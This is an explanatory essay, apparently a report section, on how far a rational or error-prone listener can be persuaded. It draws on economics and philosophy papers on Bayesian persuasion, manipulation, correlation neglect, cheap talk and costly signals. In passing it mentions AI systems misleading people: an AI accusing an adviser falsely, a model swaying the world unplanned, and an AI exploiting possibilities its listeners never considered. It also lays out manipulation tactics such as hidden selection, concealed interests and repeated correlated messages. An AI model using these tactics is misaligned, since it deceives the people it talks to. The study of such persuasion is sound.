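Allowing the persuader to lie can lower the limit on how far a rational listener can be persuaded, but cannot raise it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader gains at least as much in their model, where lying is ruled out, as in any other arrangement for communicating, including those that allow lies. The listener knows when a persuader is free to lie and discounts the message accordingly. In the extreme case, Little shows that a persuader who wants the same outcome whatever the facts are, and who can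 say anything without penalty, cannot persuade a Bayesian listener at all.

Little also complains that models with this kind of commitment offer mainly technical insights and are poorly suited to explaining election campaigns, partisan media and lobbying. They may well be poor descriptions of what persuaders do, but the model still works as a ceiling as long as real persuaders facing a rational listener can't beat the prosecutor.

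### If the two sides start from different beliefs

The prosecutor's 60% is a forecast, and it depends on what share of defendants the forecaster thinks are guilty. Suppose the prosecutor thinks 90% are guilty, while the judge still thinks 30%. The prosecutor then expects the judge to convict about 94% of defendants, which is all of the guilty plus three sevenths of the rest. If he is right about how many are guilty, the judge will convict 94%. So p/t limits how often the listener *expects* to act, and a persuader with a more accurate view of the world may do much better. The limit for false claims is more robust, because the judge still convicts only three sevenths of innocent defendants, however many the prosecutor thinks there are.

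Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove more generally that when two people disagree about a claim but agree on how reliable a test of it is, each expects the result to bring the other closer to their own view on average. The more informative the test, the more movement they expect. Neither expects their own view to shift on average. Suppose Anne gives a claim a 20% chance, Bob gives it 80%, and the test is right 75% of the time. Anne expects Bob to come down to about 69%, and Bob expects Anne to go up to about 31%. Both can therefore want more evidence, each expecting it to persuade the other.

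The reason is that the two posteriors are tied together. The test result multiplies both people's odds by the same likelihood ratio, so Anne's posterior and the two priors are enough to work out Bob's:

Bob's posterior odds = Anne's posterior odds × (Bob's prior odds / Anne's prior odds)

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, conclude that disagreement changes how likely a persuader thinks each result is. This can benefit the persuader greatly, though it does not provide "more ways" to persuade.

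In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three levels probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, so she expects a benefit of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, so he expects 1.7. By her probabilities, a pilot study that revealed the exact benefit would probably lower his expectation. Instead, she commissions one that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his expectation falls to 1.5. If it isn't, his expectation rises to 1.83. She thinks the second result is 90% likely, so she expects his effort to rise to 1.8 on average, even further above her own estimate of the benefit.

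This doesn't contradict Kartik and colleagues' theorem. With more than two possibilities, it applies only to tests whose results can be ranked from bad news to good, and the result "either 1 or 2" is neither bad news nor good.

The example also shows that the limit for false claims depends on the listener's own probabilities. When the pilot study rules out a benefit of 1.5, the bureaucrat's confidence that the benefit is 2 rises from 50% to 83%. By the formula, if the benefit isn't 2, a persuader can get him to 83% at most 20% of the time. That is correct by his probabilities, but by the politician's it happens 89% of the time, because she thinks that if the benefit isn't 2, it is almost certainly 1, which he has hardly considered. The formula averages over the different ways a claim can be false, weighted by how likely the listener thinks each one is. If the truth is something the listener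 thinks very improbable, a persuader can use it to push the listener's confidence in a false claim far above the supposed limit without saying anything untrue.

### If the listener has not thought of everything

Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. So the rule implies that nobody could be persuaded of something they consider impossible. In practice, people do sometimes change their whole view of what is possible, though reluctantly, and Galperti (2019) points out in *Persuasion* that the standard Bayesian framework can't describe how.

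*Hide or Surprise?* (Galperti, 2015), an earlier working paper, works through another court case. A lawyer wants the largest possible refund for a client whose loss is $0, $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000, with probabilities of 35%, 40%, 15% and 10%. The judge believes that only $0 and $2,000 are possible, assigns them probabilities of 70% and 30%, and awards whichever amount seems most likely. The lawyer must report the results of any investigation in full. If the evidence rules out both of the judge's possibilities, the judge abandons that view and adopts the lawyer's probabilities.

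The lawyer now has two new options. The first is to hide a possibility with a test that gives the same result for losses of $1,000 and $2,000. The judge, who thinks a $1,000 loss is impossible, will conclude that the loss was $2,000. The second is to surprise the judge with evidence that the loss was either $1,000 or $3,000, arranged so that the two are equally likely. The judge then awards $3,000. By combining these options, the lawyer can get an average refund of about $1,800, compared with at most $1,600 from always hiding the unexpected losses and at most $1,500 from never hiding them. The average loss is only $1,000, and with no investigation the judge would award nothing.

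An AI that knew of possibilities its listeners had never thought of would often be in this lawyer's position. But this knowledge is not always an advantage. Galperti also gives an example in which the persuader would do better if the listener had known all the possibilities from the start.

### If the listener does not know how the persuader chose the evidence

The ceiling assumes that the listener knows how likely each message was under each hypothesis. The persuader described earlier, who shows only the best of ten traffic counts, moves a trusting listener from 20% to 43% sure that bypasses work. If the listener supports the bypass once she is 40% sure, the formulas imply that a persuader can win her over at most 50% of the time, and at most 37.5% of the time if bypasses don't work. This persuader succeeds about 91% of the time overall, and 89% of the time if they don't work. Although every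 count is genuine, the persuader exceeds the ceiling because the listener doesn't know about the other nine.

Some kinds of selection are harmless if the listener sees all the data. In *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, Gandenberger (2017) imagines a selfish scientist, Mammona, who tests a drug until the results look good enough or the money runs out. A more scrupulous scientist, Charis, fixes the number of patients in advance. If they get identical data, a Bayesian regulator should normally draw the same conclusion from both trials, because Mammona's decision to stop depended only on data that the regulator can also see. This no longer holds if the regulator suspects Mammona of running an earlier, unreported pilot study. A regulator who announces rules in advance may also have reason to demand stronger evidence from trials like Mammona's,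 to discourage companies from choosing them.

People who have seen the same evidence can also disagree about how much it is worth. If two people agree on the likelihoods, the same evidence can't push them in opposite directions on a yes-or-no question. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes a case in which people do seem to have moved in opposite directions. In 2018, Christine Blasey Ford testified to the US Senate that Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee, had sexually assaulted her, which he denied. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Days later only 22% were, with 73% of Democrats believing Ford and 74% of Republicans believing Kavanaugh. Two Bayesians could diverge like this if they began with different views about which witnesses and sources to trust.

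If so, a persuader may need to establish trust before offering any evidence. Freeborn and colleagues looked for signs of this in 3,051 discussions on r/ChangeMyView. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to change the original poster's mind, while those that challenged assumptions or relied on logic and evidence were less likely to. A language model labelled the replies, with limited human checking, and the concessions may have worked just because they were polite. But the result fits the idea that the same evidence counts for more when it comes from someone the listener trusts. The ceiling already allows for this if the listener has judged correctly how far to trust the persuader, but a persuader who gains more trust than they deserve can exceed it.

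The persuader may even supply the listener's theory of where the evidence came from. *Using Models to Persuade* assumes that everyone already has the data and that the persuader offers an interpretation, which listeners find more convincing the better it fits. This limits the persuader, because interpretations that fit the data well tend to move beliefs less. But listeners may be misled most when the true explanation fits badly. For example, a fund manager who has had five good years by luck can attribute them to skill, which fits those years much better than luck does.

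## Truthful argument, manipulation and the ceiling on each

A fund manager who credits five lucky years to skill may report every return accurately and believe his own explanation. Whether he is manipulating his investors depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers dispute. The answer matters because truthful argument can move a listener only as far as the evidence supports, while the ceiling on manipulation depends on which mistakes the listener makes, and one common mistake can remove that ceiling entirely.

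### What counts as manipulation

In most accounts, manipulation bypasses the target's reason, tricks them or pressures them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026).

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason doesn't fit ordinary manipulators. A man who makes his sister feel guilty about moving abroad needs her to think about what he said. The idea better fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a hidden message makes someone buy a Coke without thinking, but subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like that. A weaker version of the idea requires only that the influence escape notice. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* takes this view, defining online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses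 in how they decide. But nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, and most people would call them manipulative.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a broader definition in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), suggesting that manipulation "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He doesn't think any single definition covers every case.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to the situation, or attention to something that hardly matters. Iago does all three to his victim in *Othello*. The account has trouble explaining why a teenager who nags for a new phone is manipulative, since the teenager deceives nobody. Pressure accounts can explain the nagging, because it makes refusal unpleasant, but they don't explain why Iago is manipulative.

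In his 2025 "Mistake Account", Robert Noggle tries to explain both trickery and pressure as ways manipulators get people to make mistakes. Trickery produces mistaken beliefs, emotions or patterns of attention, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, as when a parent who thinks the phone is a bad idea buys it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure always works like this. It seems doubtful, since the parent may have correctly judged that a month of peace is worth buying the phone.

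So far, "manipulation" has meant influence that works by deceiving listeners or exploiting flaws in their reasoning, which is close to the trickery account. This definition leaves out some kinds of pressure, whose ceilings need separate calculations. Someone who sulks until he gets his way may change people's beliefs only about how unpleasant it is to refuse him. Like a bribe or a threat, sulking lowers the confidence a person needs before giving in, so its ceiling depends on how unpleasant the persuader can make a refusal.

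Some accounts of manipulation also require intent, which makes them hard to apply to software. An algorithm might try many versions of a website and keep whichever sells most. If a person had chosen the same design for the same reason, we might well call it manipulative, but the algorithm may not intend anything. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation as influence exerted without regard for whether the method reveals any reasons to the target. On that view, the model in Altman's scenario could be manipulating people, even though it convinces the world of something without anyone having planned it. Intent doesn't change the ceiling on manipulation, because a flaw in someone's reasoning lets them be misled as far by accident as by design.

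### Selective truth, justified fear and floods of facts

The definitions give different answers in cases where the persuader says nothing false.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her position. She doesn't mention them because she thinks he would be wrong to doubt it on those grounds. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". It requires that Anna be trying to persuade Bob of something she sincerely believes and considers justified, that she deliberately leave out a fact for fear that it will mislead him, and that Bob have no compelling reason to expect the omission.

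Anna's influence is hidden, so it counts as manipulation on a covert-influence account. It is less clear whether the trickery account covers it, because some versions require the manipulator to intend to cause a belief she herself considers faulty, and Anna thinks she is leading Bob to the truth. The best reply is that she also makes him believe he has heard everything he would want to know, which she knows is false. Breakey points out that persuaders usually present themselves as frank and fully informed because it makes their case more convincing.

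Breakey doesn't object to a barrister or a car salesman leaving things out, since everyone expects them to. He also accepts that someone with only two minutes will use them for the strongest points. Similarly, in Bayesian theory, selecting evidence gets a persuader past the p/t ceiling only if the listener doesn't know about the selection. Bob's innocent expectations therefore help make Anna's behaviour both manipulative and effective.

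Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may tell smokers nothing new, and they work by arousing fear. On the trickery account, whether they are manipulative depends on whether the fear fits the danger. A heavy smoker has good reason to fear lung cancer, so showing them the pictures is not manipulative. The same picture on a leaflet against a new bus stop would be manipulative, since any fear it caused would far exceed the risk. This is a better answer than treating every non-rational influence as manipulation, which would make both the lung pictures and wearing a suit to a job interview manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers both conclusions implausible.

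Suppose someone sends a friend forty true stories about dogs biting children. The friend might come to worry more about dogs than about cars, although cars are far more dangerous. The stories direct her attention to the lesser risk, which is a fault on Noggle's view even though each story is true. They might also wear her down, and the philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that people whose resistance to temptation is exhausted form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. And if thirty of the stories describe the same incident, she may be counting it thirty times.

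Presenting many facts isn't manipulative in itself, since textbooks do it. Influence passes Breakey's "sunlight test" if it would still work when the listener understood what the persuader was doing. The pictures of lungs would probably pass, but Anna's omission and the thirty stories about one dog wouldn't. An AI that fills a conversation with claims might pass or fail, depending on how it chose them. The test isn't perfect, since nagging also passes.

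### The ceiling on truthful argument

Someone may believe less than the evidence supports because she lacks the evidence or because she hasn't worked out what it implies. A Bayesian listener never has the second problem, because she instantly draws every conclusion that follows from what she knows. Real people often have it, which is why a mathematical proof can convince someone who already accepted all the axioms.

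The ceiling on truthful argument is therefore the belief a listener would reach with all the available evidence and unlimited time to think about it. How close a persuader can bring her to that belief depends partly on how hard it is to find a good case. Wojtowicz (2024) studies this as a computer science problem in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* A persuader has a list of true facts and may report any selection of them. The listener takes the selection at face value and revises her probability. The problem is to determine whether any selection would bring that probability to a given level, such as 90%.

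Wojtowicz proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a given selection works, but no method can always find a working one quickly unless P = NP. That would mean every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which most computer scientists think is false.

The search is hard because each new fact can change what the others mean. A man's fingerprints on a window look incriminating. They look innocent once the jury learns that he used to live in the house, and incriminating again when it learns that someone replaced the window after he left. So a persuader can't just score each fact separately and report the highest-scoring ones.

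A barrister choosing witnesses faces much the same difficulty. Suppose each witness rules out some of the innocent explanations but also says something that weakens the case. The barrister then needs as few witnesses as possible who between them rule out every innocent explanation. This is the set cover problem, which computer scientists have long known to be NP-hard, and one can prove Wojtowicz's theorem by turning set cover into a persuasion problem. (The published proof uses a different puzzle and contains a slip: it treats groups with no member common to all of them as if no two groups overlapped. The theorem is still true.)

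Speed adds relatively little to a search through selections of facts, because each additional fact doubles the number of possible selections. Thirty facts allow about a billion. If a human team could just try every selection from thirty facts, a machine a thousand times faster could do the same for only forty facts in the same time, and one a million times faster for only fifty.

But this is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real persuasion resembles it. Cherry-picking is sometimes easy. As Wojtowicz acknowledges, if the facts are measurements and the claim is that their average is high, the persuader can just report the highest ones. Even when there are too many selections to try them all, good shortcuts may find a strong case, though perhaps not the best one. AI would presumably gain most on problems that are too hard for people but don't require anything close to an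 exhaustive search. It would have plenty of persuasive work to compete for, since Wojtowicz cites a 1995 estimate that persuasion makes up a quarter of GDP, including much of law, advertising and politics.

A listener can easily check whether the facts she has heard support a claim, but it is harder to check whether a different selection of facts would support the opposite claim equally well, because she would have to do the persuader's search herself. If the persuader is much better at searching than she is, she may need help from a similarly capable searcher.

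Better search can bring people closer to the ceiling on truthful argument, but it doesn't raise that ceiling. It can also help a persuader who cherry-picks facts take people past it. The listener in Wojtowicz's theorem doesn't adjust for how the persuader selected the facts, so the theorem applies to both Anna and a persuader whose selection fairly represents the whole.

### New interpretations of known facts

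A persuader may also reinterpret facts everyone already has, as in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Using Models to Persuade*. Wojtowicz treats finding a convincing interpretation as the same computational problem as finding convincing facts.

How far an interpretation can move someone depends on how well her present one fits. Suppose a listener adopts a new interpretation only if it makes the known facts at least as probable as her old one did. By Bayes' rule, her new probability for the claim is at most her prior divided by the probability of the facts under the new interpretation. That probability can't be lower than it was under the old one, so

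new probability ≤ prior / probability of the facts under the old interpretation

An investor might think there is a 5% chance that a fund manager is skilled, and attribute the manager's results to luck, with an even chance of a good year. Two good years in a row have a 25% probability under luck, so no story about skill can raise the investor's belief that the manager is skilled above 20% (5% divided by 25%). Five good years in a row have a probability of only about 3% under luck. Since 5% divided by 3% is more than one, the limit disappears. The manager can say that a skilled person was bound to succeed every year and that an unskilled one was bound to fail at least once. The record has a 5% probability under that story, so the story fits better than luck does, and an investor who accepts it becomes certain that the manager is skilled.

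### Listeners who misjudge evidence

de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, give a general method for finding the ceiling when a listener makes mistakes. It works whenever her belief after a message depends only on her prior and on what a Bayesian would have concluded from the same message. They call the rule that turns the correct posterior into her actual one a distortion function. The persuader can then use the same graph and string as before, after relabelling the graph to show what the persuader gets at each *correct* posterior.

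With a single threshold, the relabelling only requires replacing t in p/t with the belief a Bayesian would reach on evidence just strong enough to make this listener act. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) does this for the prosecutor and the judge. Suppose the judge moves only halfway from her prior of 30% to the correct posterior. To reach 50%, she needs evidence that would take a Bayesian to 70%, so the prosecutor can get at most 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of defendants convicted instead of 60%.

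The same calculation works for other mistakes. In each row of the table, the judge starts with a prior of 30%, convicts at 50% and hears the result of one investigation.

| Judge | Correct posterior needed | Most defendants convicted | Share of innocent defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| Moves half as far as she should | 70% | 43% | 18% |
| Moves one and a half times as far | 43% | 69% | 56% |
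| Gives the base rate half its proper weight | 40% | 76% | 65% |
| Ignores the base rate | 30% | 100% | 100% |

The base rate is the share of all defendants who are guilty. A judge who ignores it starts by assuming that guilt and innocence are equally likely, so uninformative evidence is enough for her to convict everyone. De Clippel and Zhang cite studies finding that real judges sometimes neglect base rates.

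A completely stubborn listener never changes her mind, and a completely gullible one believes whatever the persuader suggests. But the mistakes between these extremes can't be ranked from safest to most dangerous. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, for a large class of rules for updating beliefs, including Bayes' rule, no rule is better for the persuader than another in every situation. In one of their examples, a customer biased against a firm's product can end up better off, on average, than one who judges the evidence correctly, because the firm has to provide better information before the biased customer will buy.

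### Listeners who move only part of the way

Experiments often find that people change their minds less than Bayes' rule requires. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, ask what happens when a persuader can send such a listener one message after another. If she gives equal weight to her old belief and the correct posterior,

new belief = ½ × old belief + ½ × correct posterior

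With a prior of 30%, even conclusive proof raises her belief only to 65%, which is half of 30% plus half of 100%. No single message can raise it further, however clever its author.

Repeating the proof helps if she treats each belief as her starting point for the next message. Her confidence then rises from 65% to 82.5% to about 91%. If she needs to be 90% sure before acting, a persuader with conclusive proof must present it three times. Her caution protects her against false claims but also makes her slow to accept true ones. If she instead keeps returning to her original 30%, she never gets past 65%, however often she sees the proof. Azrieli and Das consider the first kind of listener more natural, but their model doesn't show which kind most people are.

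Further messages also give the prosecutor another chance to win a conviction. When his investigation shows that a defendant is innocent, the half-weight judge still thinks there is a 15% chance of guilt. He can order a second investigation that gives a false guilty result for about 3% of these defendants, and she will convict that 3%. This raises the conviction rate from about 43% to 45%.

The prosecutor can never exceed the Bayesian ceiling of 60%, though, even with unlimited investigations. If a defendant is innocent, evidence can't raise a Bayesian judge's *odds* of guilt on average. After each message, the half-weight judge's odds are at most halfway between her old odds and the Bayesian ones, so they can't rise on average either. To convict, she needs her odds to rise from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 7/3. For an innocent defendant, the chance that this ever happens is at most 3/7. Even if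 the prosecutor also gets every guilty defendant convicted, the overall conviction rate is at most 60%.

Some persuaders do gain from a cautious listener. A persuader who only wants to maximize the listener's confidence can't raise a Bayesian's average confidence above her prior, here 30%. With a half-weight listener, he can raise the average by finding out whether the claim is true and showing her the result. If it is true, he repeats the proof until she is almost certain. If it is false, he shows her once and stops, which leaves her at 15%. Her average confidence is then about 40%. Azrieli and Das show that a persuader can do even better, though they don't know the best strategy. They conclude that his power over this kind of listener is limited however many messages he sends.

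### Listeners who count the same evidence repeatedly

That limit disappears for a listener with correlation neglect, who treats related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Suppose she gives a claim a 30% chance and reads about a study with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her odds should rise from 3:7 to 4.5:7, a probability of about 39%. If she then reads nine more articles about the same study, she should stay at 39%. But if she thinks each article describes a new study, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 every time.

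| Articles about the same study | Correct probability | Probability with correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 39% | 49% |
| 3 | 39% | 59% |
| 5 | 39% | 76% |
| 10 | 39% | 96% |

De Clippel and Zhang's method doesn't apply to this mistake. A Bayesian would be at 39% after one article or ten, while this listener would be at 39% after one and 96% after ten, so no distortion function can turn the correct posterior into hers.

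Correlation neglect would also let the prosecutor exceed his 60% limit. He could order one very weak test, which returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and about 92% of innocent ones, and have ten experts report the result separately. The judge knows that each report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. But if she thinks each expert ran a separate test, ten reports of "guilty" raise her estimate of the probability of guilt from 30% to 50%, and she convicts. The prosecutor would win about 94% of his cases this way, or more than 99% with a hundred experts and an even weaker test.

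In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) prove the stronger result that a persuader with enough messages can make such a listener believe almost anything, and can choose a different belief for her depending on what is true. The chance of success approaches 100% as the number of messages grows.

Suppose a malicious persuader wants someone to believe a claim when it is false and doubt it when it is true. If all his messages agree, he can't succeed more than half the time, however many he sends, because a message that supports a claim must be more likely to arrive when the claim is true. To do better, he has to send conflicting messages in carefully chosen proportions.

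In an example from Levy and colleagues, a listener starts out 50% confident in a claim and gets ten reports, each of which is right 60% of the time. When the claim is true, the persuader arranges for all ten to support it a third of the time and for exactly four to support it otherwise, which keeps each report 60% accurate. A listener who thinks the reports are independent takes four out of ten as evidence against the claim, and her confidence falls to about 31%. When the claim is false, the persuader does the reverse, so none support it a third of the time and six support it otherwise. The listener ends up favoring the wrong answer two thirds of the time, although she is right about how reliable each report is. If she understood the arrangement, she would always learn the truth, because four or ten supporting reports arrive only when the claim is true, and none or six only when it is false.

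Levy and colleagues describe their model as a worst case. They cite experiments in which people neglect correlation, but the listener in their model never suspects that the messages are connected, however many arrive. If the listener in the table were suspicious enough to give each new article half the weight of the one before, even an endless supply of articles would count for no more than two independent studies, and her confidence would never pass 49%. Whether repetition has a ceiling in practice therefore depends on how quickly people begin to discount it, which they will do later if a persuader can make one source look like many.

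Competition between persuaders may not solve the problem. In *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, the same three economists model rival political campaigns that target voters with correlation neglect. The campaigns can manipulate these voters even when the voters correctly judge how informative each campaign is by itself. Competition moves different groups of voters in different ways and pushes those at the extremes further apart, so the rivals' efforts don't simply cancel out.

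## Whether a persuader with its own interests can be believed

The prosecutor who chose his investigations had to report whatever they found, but most persuaders can say what they like. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener can't check, such as a mechanic's remark that a car needs a lot of work. A customer who knows the mechanic profits from repairs has reason to doubt him, but he knows more about cars than she does, so ignoring him completely would be a mistake.

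### How much cheap talk can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information a persuader like the mechanic can convey to a rational listener. Suppose the car needs between £0 and £1,000 of work, with every amount equally likely. The customer wants to spend exactly what it needs. The mechanic knows the amount and wants her to spend £50 more, and she knows the mechanic wants the extra £50. For both of them, losses grow with the square of the error, so large errors matter much more than small ones.

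He can't just tell her the figure. If she believed his figures, he would add £50 to each. Knowing this, she would subtract £50, so he would add £100, and so on until the figures meant nothing.

Vaguer statements can survive, because they force him to exaggerate a lot or not at all. Suppose he describes every job as small, medium or large, and she takes these to mean the following:

| Message | Work needed | What she spends |
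|---|---|---|
| Small | Under £133 | £67 |
| Medium | £133 to £467 | £300 |
| Large | Over £467 | £733 |

If the car needs £100 of work, he would like her to spend £150. She would spend £83 less than that if he called the job small and £150 more if he called it medium, so he truthfully calls it small.

The boundaries have to fall where he is indifferent between two messages. To find them, measure everything in thousands of pounds, so that the work needed lies between 0 and 1, and let b be the extra amount he wants her to spend, here 1/20. The listener spends the midpoint of whichever category she hears. At a boundary aᵢ, he wants her to spend aᵢ + b, which must be halfway between the midpoints on either side:

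aᵢ + b = ½ × [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging this shows that each category must be wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has width w, then N categories have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b. The total must be 1 and w must be more than zero, so

2N(N−1)b < 1

The largest N that satisfies this is the greatest number of messages the listener can usefully distinguish. When b is 1/20, three categories give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the limit is three. When b is 1/4, even two categories give exactly 1, so the only category left covers every possible amount and she learns nothing from the message.

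| Extra spending the mechanic wants | Most messages she can distinguish | Her typical error |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 7 | £57 |
| £50 | 3 | £126 |
| £100 | 2 | £176 |
| £250 or more | 1 | £289 |

(The typical error is the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight.)

The mechanic never gets his extra money, because in every row the customer spends £500 on average, which is what the car needs on average. Her errors also hurt him, since she sometimes spends far more or far less than he would like. He would be better off if he could commit to telling the truth.

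As with the prosecutor, greater intelligence doesn't raise the limit, which depends only on b. If the mechanic found a moving speech that always made the customer spend more, he would give it whenever he wanted her to, and a rational customer would allow for that. Little uses similar reasoning about a persuader who wants the same thing whatever the facts are. If one message worked better than the others, he would always send it, so it would carry no information.

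But the customer has to know what the mechanic wants. If she wrongly thinks he is disinterested, she will believe his exact figures and he will get his £50 every time. A persuader may therefore gain more by hiding its interests than by improving its arguments. A second opinion can help. Lu (2017) finds that consulting advisers with small, opposite biases is useful, though even then the listener doesn't learn everything they know.

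### Ways to earn belief

Sometimes a persuader can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, credits the economists Grossman and Milgrom with starting the study of this case in 1981. Under the right conditions, a rational listener learns everything the persuader knows about the question, because she assumes that any withheld evidence would hurt the persuader's case.

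Suppose an inspector grades used cars from 1 to 5, each grade is equally common, and a car is worth £1,000 per grade. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would pay the average value, £3,000, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show theirs. Buyers would then infer that anyone not showing a certificate had a 3 or lower, worth £2,000 on average, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. The remaining cars would be worth £1,500 on average, so sellers with a 2 would also show their certificates, and only sellers with a 1 would have no reason to.

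This works only if buyers know that every seller has a certificate. If half the sellers have none, and their cars are just as good on average, sellers with a 1 or a 2 can pretend to have none either. A car offered without a certificate then sells for about £2,570, even if the seller is hiding a grade of 1. An AI that seems to know everything could hardly claim not to know an obvious point, so its silence on one should count against it. But if the point is less obvious, the listener may not realise there was anything to mention.

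Another way to be believed is to send a costly signal, an act that listeners believe because faking it wouldn't be worthwhile. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973. Suppose a strong programmer's work on a job is worth £300 to employers and a weak programmer's is worth £200. Half of the applicants are strong, and employers pay what they expect the work to be worth. If employers can't tell which applicants are strong, they pay everyone £250.

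Now suppose that writing an application tailored to the job costs a strong programmer £30 worth of effort and a weak one £120, because the weak one struggles to understand what the job involves. Employers offer £300 to people who send tailored applications and £200 to the rest. The extra £100 is worth £30 of effort but not £120, so only the strong programmers tailor their applications, and employers are right to believe them. The application works because of the difference in cost, even if it contains no evidence of ability. If software cut both costs to £1, everybody would send a tailored application and employers would go back to paying £250.

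Reputation can also make cheap talk believable, as long as the persuader has more to lose from a lie than to gain. Suppose a mechanic expects another £600 of profit from a regular customer and thinks there is a 20% chance that she would catch him lying and leave. A lie costs him £120 on average, so he won't tell one to gain £50, but he might to gain £200. Reputation therefore protects listeners less well when the persuader has a lot to gain from a lie. According to Little, a concern for reputation can also distort what persuaders say, because one who wants to seem competent may tell listeners what they already believe or make stronger claims than the evidence supports.

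A company whose AI talks to millions of people has far more future business to lose than a mechanic does. Someone who runs an anonymous account has very little to lose, because they can always open another. Lies may also be harder to catch if each listener sees only their own conversation.

Finally, a persuader can speak through an institution that listeners partly trust. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) imagine a head of state who wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The firm initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the economy is good. It will invest 2 if it becomes at least 75% sure that the economy is good, 0 if it becomes at least 75% sure that the economy is bad, and 1 otherwise. The head of state decides how the central bank will prepare a report on the economy, but the firm knows that she may secretly dictate the result.

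If the bank is fully independent, the leader is in the same position as the prosecutor. She does best if the bank reports "good" in three quarters of good economies and one quarter of bad ones, which produces an average investment of 1.5. Now suppose there is a one in three chance that she dictates the result. If the firm still invested 2 after a good report, she would dictate "good" whenever she could, and under the same reporting rule a good report would be too weak to justify that investment. So she has to ask the bank to report the true state of the economy. A good report then leaves the firm 75% sure that the economy is good, despite the risk of interference, and average investment is about 1.33.

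If the bank is even slightly less trustworthy than that, no report can make the firm invest 2, and investment drops to 1. A small loss of trust can therefore greatly reduce a persuader's influence. Up to that point, though, distrust raises the firm's expected profit, because the leader has to let a partly trusted bank reveal more than a fully independent one. An AI company that publishes rules for how its model answers may be in a similar position if users suspect that the company sometimes overrides those rules.

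### AI and the price of a signal

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies a real market much like the programmers' one. On Freelancer.com, employers advertise small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the particular job.

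Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. This was a substantial advantage, given that workers asked for about $149 on average and typically spent less than two minutes reading the advertisement and writing the proposal. Those who spent longer wrote more closely tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

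By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $14.85. The website had introduced a tool that wrote proposals at the click of a button. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and those that workers spent less time on tended to score higher. A high score also no longer predicted a good result. Employers were apparently still paying for something that had stopped being informative, perhaps because they were slow to notice. But the later ratings came from only 1,659 hires, so there may still have been a weak link between scores and results.

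Galdin and Silbert also built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since real proposals kept some of their value.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications submitted on the same website around the time the tool arrived. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The drop came within the first month and was larger among experienced employers. Employers relied more on workers' past record on the site instead, and its correlation with getting a reply rose by 22%. This is a sensible response, but it disadvantages newcomers with no record. The economists found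 no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed over the few months they studied.

AI writing help can make applicants harder or easier to judge. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, 2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then asked employers and investors to judge how expert the writers were. On average, the judges' errors were 4–9% larger when writers could use ChatGPT. But among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and the judges became more accurate, presumably because some experts had been hard to recognise from their English.

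Much political persuasion also relies on effort as a signal. The politician whose AI falsely accused an adviser treated many emails from constituents as confirmation of the accusation. That would have been reasonable when each email took somebody half an hour to write, but it isn't when one system can write them all.

### Whether people discount an AI's words

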